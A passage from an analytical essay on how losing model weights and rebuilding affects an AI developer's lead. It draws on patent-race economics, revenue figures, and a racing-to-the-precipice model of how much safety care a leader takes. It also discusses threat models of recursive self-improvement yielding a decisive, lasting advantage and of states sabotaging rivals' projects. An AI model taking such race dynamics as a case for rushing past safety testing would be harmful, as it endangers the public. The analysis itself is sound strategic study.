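The length of a rebuild matters less than whether a follower can begin recursive self-improvement before the rebuild ends. In the worked example, the leader is 5 points ahead and gains 18 points a year, while the follower gains 14. Suppose recursive self-improvement becomes possible, through automated research, at a level 2 points above the leader's best model, and any developer who reaches that level then gains 90 points a year.

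If nothing goes wrong, the leader gets there in 1.3 months. The follower has 7 points to cover and needs six months, so the leader has a 4.7-month head start, worth 35 points at the new pace. The table shows how the head start changes if the leader loses its weights today and returns with an equally good model.

| Rebuild delay | Leader starts its recursion | Follower starts its recursion | Leader's advantage once both have started |
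| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No loss | Month 1.3 | Month 6 | +35 points |
| 3 months | Month 4.3 | Month 6 | +12.5 points |
| 6 months | Month 7.3 | Month 6 | −10 points |
| 12 months | Month 13.3 | Month 6 | −55 points |

In ordinary times the six-month rebuild left this leader 2 points behind, a gap it could hope to close. Here it ends 10 points behind a follower improving at the same speed, so the gap doesn't close. Retained progress also matters more. If the leader retained 3 points, the middle estimate, it would return just above the level that makes a recursion possible, in the same month as the follower, and end up about 1 point ahead.

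Suppose instead that the leader loses its weights three months into its recursion, when it is about 24 points ahead. If the follower reaches the same level on schedule and starts its own recursion, the leader again returns from a six-month rebuild 10 points behind. If the follower can't automate its research, perhaps because it has too few chips, it keeps gaining 14 points a year, and the leader returns still in first place, 17 points ahead.

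A developer in a recursion also loses its researchers when it loses its weights, because its AI systems were doing the research. Its human staff could take over again, but even at their full old pace of 18 points a year they would gain only 9 points in six months, a fifth of what the AI systems would have gained. They also might not fully understand the newest methods, which AI systems developed. The middle estimate's retained share of a third is therefore much too high here.

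Old copies lose their value quickly for the same reason. At 90 points a year, a developer that restores a month-old copy loses 7.5 points, almost as much as it would lose in a six-month rebuild at 18 points a year.

### Whether a follower gives up or overtakes

The calculation above assumes that everyone keeps racing. Economists have studied when this is true, mostly for companies competing to patent an invention.

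Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole's *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) showed that a tiny head start can be enough to end a race. If each company can see the other's progress and respond at once, the leader can match any extra effort by the follower. The follower can't win, so it drops out. A follower has reason to stay if it can overtake the leader, which the economists called leapfrogging. It can do this if it gets ahead before the leader notices, or if the invention takes several steps and success at one of them can put it in front.

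Harris and Vickers reached a similar result in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985). Two players take turns spending money to move toward a finish line, and luck plays no part. From most positions, one player gives up immediately and the other proceeds as if it were alone. The player that continues is the one with the better combination of distance left, costs, patience and value placed on the prize. After a setback, the former leader may therefore be the one that gives up. Their *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) adds luck. Both players then keep going, the leader usually works harder than the follower, and both work hardest when they are close together.

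The simple models fit competition between AI companies badly. Rivals can't see each other's unreleased models, as when only Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview. Progress depends partly on luck, and a single release can score several points above or below the trend. The competition also has no single finish line, and a company in second place can still earn billions of dollars.

The lead appears to change hands often. In Epoch AI's September data, first place passed from one company to another nine times between February 2024 and June 2026. After GPT-4, no model held first place longer than OpenAI's o1, which held it for 98 days. A company that loses a few months can therefore reasonably hope to regain them, provided it can still pay for the chips.

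Competition between countries fits neither model neatly. No Chinese model took first place in that period, but Chinese developers kept competing. They could do so because their models attract customers and their government wants a domestic industry. They may also expect the US lead to stay small.

A recursion would bring the race closer to the simple models, since it could create a single finish line with one large prize. If each state could also see how close the other was, the theory predicts that the one behind would stop spending. But patent-race models leave out states' option to damage the other side's project. Hendrycks and Khoja note that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. A follower with no chance of winning may therefore be more dangerous than one close behind.

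### Customers and revenue

For a company, the lost months matter even if the balance between states doesn't change. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. The rate for 2026 so far was eightfold.

A developer that stops selling loses more revenue if its revenue was growing. At its July 2026 revenue, Anthropic would have lost about $32 billion in six months without sales. If revenue had been growing 4.7-fold a year, the loss would have been about $49 billion. If the market grew at that rate, a company that returned after six months with its old revenue would have less than half its old share.

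The rebuilt model would also be worth less than the original. In *The Epoch Brief* for October 8, Elliot Stewart reported that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. A leader that rebuilds the same model would therefore have to sell it for less, against rivals that may offer something better. The company then has a commercial reason to delay its return slightly and improve the model, even if a faster rerun would preserve more of its technical lead.

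If the leader's customers move to one follower, that follower can afford more experiments and a larger next model, and it may progress faster a year later. An estimate that runs two years ahead should allow for this.

### A lead as time for safety

A leader can also use its lead to slow down and test its models without losing first place. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) is the standard model of this trade-off. Each team has a level of capability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its care. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and the chance of a disaster is 1 minus that team's care. Enmity, also from 0 to 1, is how much a team dislikes losing to a rival. At 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

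Suppose all the developers know each other's capability, and the leader chooses a level of care s. The runner-up can win only if its own level of care is lower than s minus the leader's lead.

- If it does this, it gets the full prize with a probability of almost s − lead.
- If it accepts second place, it gets s × (1 − enmity).

The runner-up holds back as long as the leader's level of care, s, is no more than the lead divided by enmity. The leader therefore takes that much care, up to the maximum of 1, so a larger lead makes the winner safer.

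In the worked example, suppose full care would set a developer back 10 points of progress, a little under seven months at the leader's pace. The table shows how much care the winner would take at the gap left by each rebuild.

| Situation | Gap between the top two | Care, if enmity is 1 | Care, if enmity is 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the loss | 5 points | 50% | 100% |
| After a 3-month rebuild | 1.5 points | 15% | 30% |
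| After a 6-month rebuild | 2 points, rival ahead | 20% | 40% |
| After a 12-month rebuild | 9 points, rival ahead | 90% | 100% |

The pattern in these percentages is useful, but they aren't forecasts, because nobody knows how much full care would slow a developer down and real companies don't choose their level of care from a formula. The race is most dangerous when the rebuild leaves the two developers nearly level, and a long rebuild makes it safer by putting the rival clearly in front. That only helps if the rival is just as willing to give up some of its lead for safety, and if no third developer is close behind it. In November 2026 a third developer was close behind. On the Artificial Analysis index, Anthropic led OpenAI by 3 points, and OpenAI led Google by 1. With Anthropic out of the race, the winner in the model would take a third as much care.

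Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) sorts possible futures by how much time developers can spend on making AI safe. In one, the leading company is willing to spend much of its lead on safety, with little help from government. If that lead is only a few months, a rebuild of the same length uses up all the time the company had for safety work without making anything safer.

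Anthropic once postponed pre-training for six weeks. At 18 points a year, a delay that long loses about 2 points. The leader in the worked example could lose that much and stay ahead with a 5-point lead, but not with the 1.5 points it has left after a three-month rebuild.

A pause forced by losing the weights doesn't replace a planned one. The leader's safety researchers would lose the model they most needed to study, and its rivals would keep developing theirs. If one of three close US companies lost its weights, the best available model would fall back by about 2 ECI points, so the rest of the world would gain about seven weeks at most. If all three lost their weights, the world would gain more time, but the companies would probably spend it rebuilding as fast as they could.

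### Pressure on everyone to hurry

A leader that has just lost its weights has strong reasons to skip testing and security work, because each month spent on them lengthens the rebuild. Harris and Vickers found that competitors try hardest when a race is close. The leader's rivals may rush too, because they now have a chance to win its customers and hire its researchers. The pressure to rush eases only if one developer comes out well ahead and believes it will stay there.

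Governments may add to the pressure if they think the loss was an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that a state that kept racing under threat of sabotage would have to spend heavily to protect its projects, leaving less for research. They see this as a benefit because it slows the bid for dominance. But sabotage may not end the race, since neither side stopped in the tabletop exercises Abecassis describes. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that poor visibility can drive states to escalate early or by mistake.

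Developers that had agreed to go slowly would feel less of this pressure. Axios' *First look* describes a July 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group wants an international agreement to delay superintelligence until 2040, with several companies in several countries improving their models slowly. Kokotajlo proposes that companies publish "everything but the model weights". A company that lost its weights under such an agreement would lose few points because progress would be slow, and it could copy other companies' recipes. The group admits that governments are unlikely to take its advice.

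### When the lost months are minor, serious or decisive

In the table below, a minor loss is one that a few weeks of ordinary competition could cause. A serious loss changes the order of the developers, or removes a lead that someone needed, but the loser can recover. A decisive loss changes which company or state gains a lead that the others can't overcome.

| Situation | What a rebuild of 3 to 12 months does | Judgment |
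| --- | --- | --- |
| One of several close US companies loses its weights at the current pace; the question is the country's lead | The best US model falls back by about 2 ECI points | Minor |
| The same loss; the question is the company's future | The company falls behind its rivals on the first day and loses tens of billions of dollars in six months | Serious, and decisive for the company if investors leave during a long rebuild |
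| A rival state already has a copy of the lost weights | The lead had gone before the loss, though the rival may now be in front | Minor if other domestic models are as good, otherwise serious |
| All the leading companies in one country lose their weights at the current pace | The country's lead of about 12 points disappears until one of them has rebuilt | Serious |
| The leader had planned to spend its lead on safety | The remaining lead is smaller than the cost of the pause, so the leader skips the pause or falls behind | Serious |
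| Progress doubles in speed during the rebuild, and followers keep up | A six-month rebuild costs 18 points instead of 9 | Serious |
| A recursion is close, and the nearest follower needs longer to reach it than the rebuild takes | The leader still starts first, with a shorter head start | Serious |
| A recursion is close, and the nearest follower can reach it before the rebuild ends | The follower starts first and may be 10 to 55 points ahead once both have started | Decisive if the first recursion gives a lasting advantage, otherwise serious |
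| A recursion is under way, and no follower can start one | The leader returns in front, having lost the length of the rebuild | Serious |
| A recursion is under way in more than one place and takes only weeks | Every rebuild outlasts it | Decisive |
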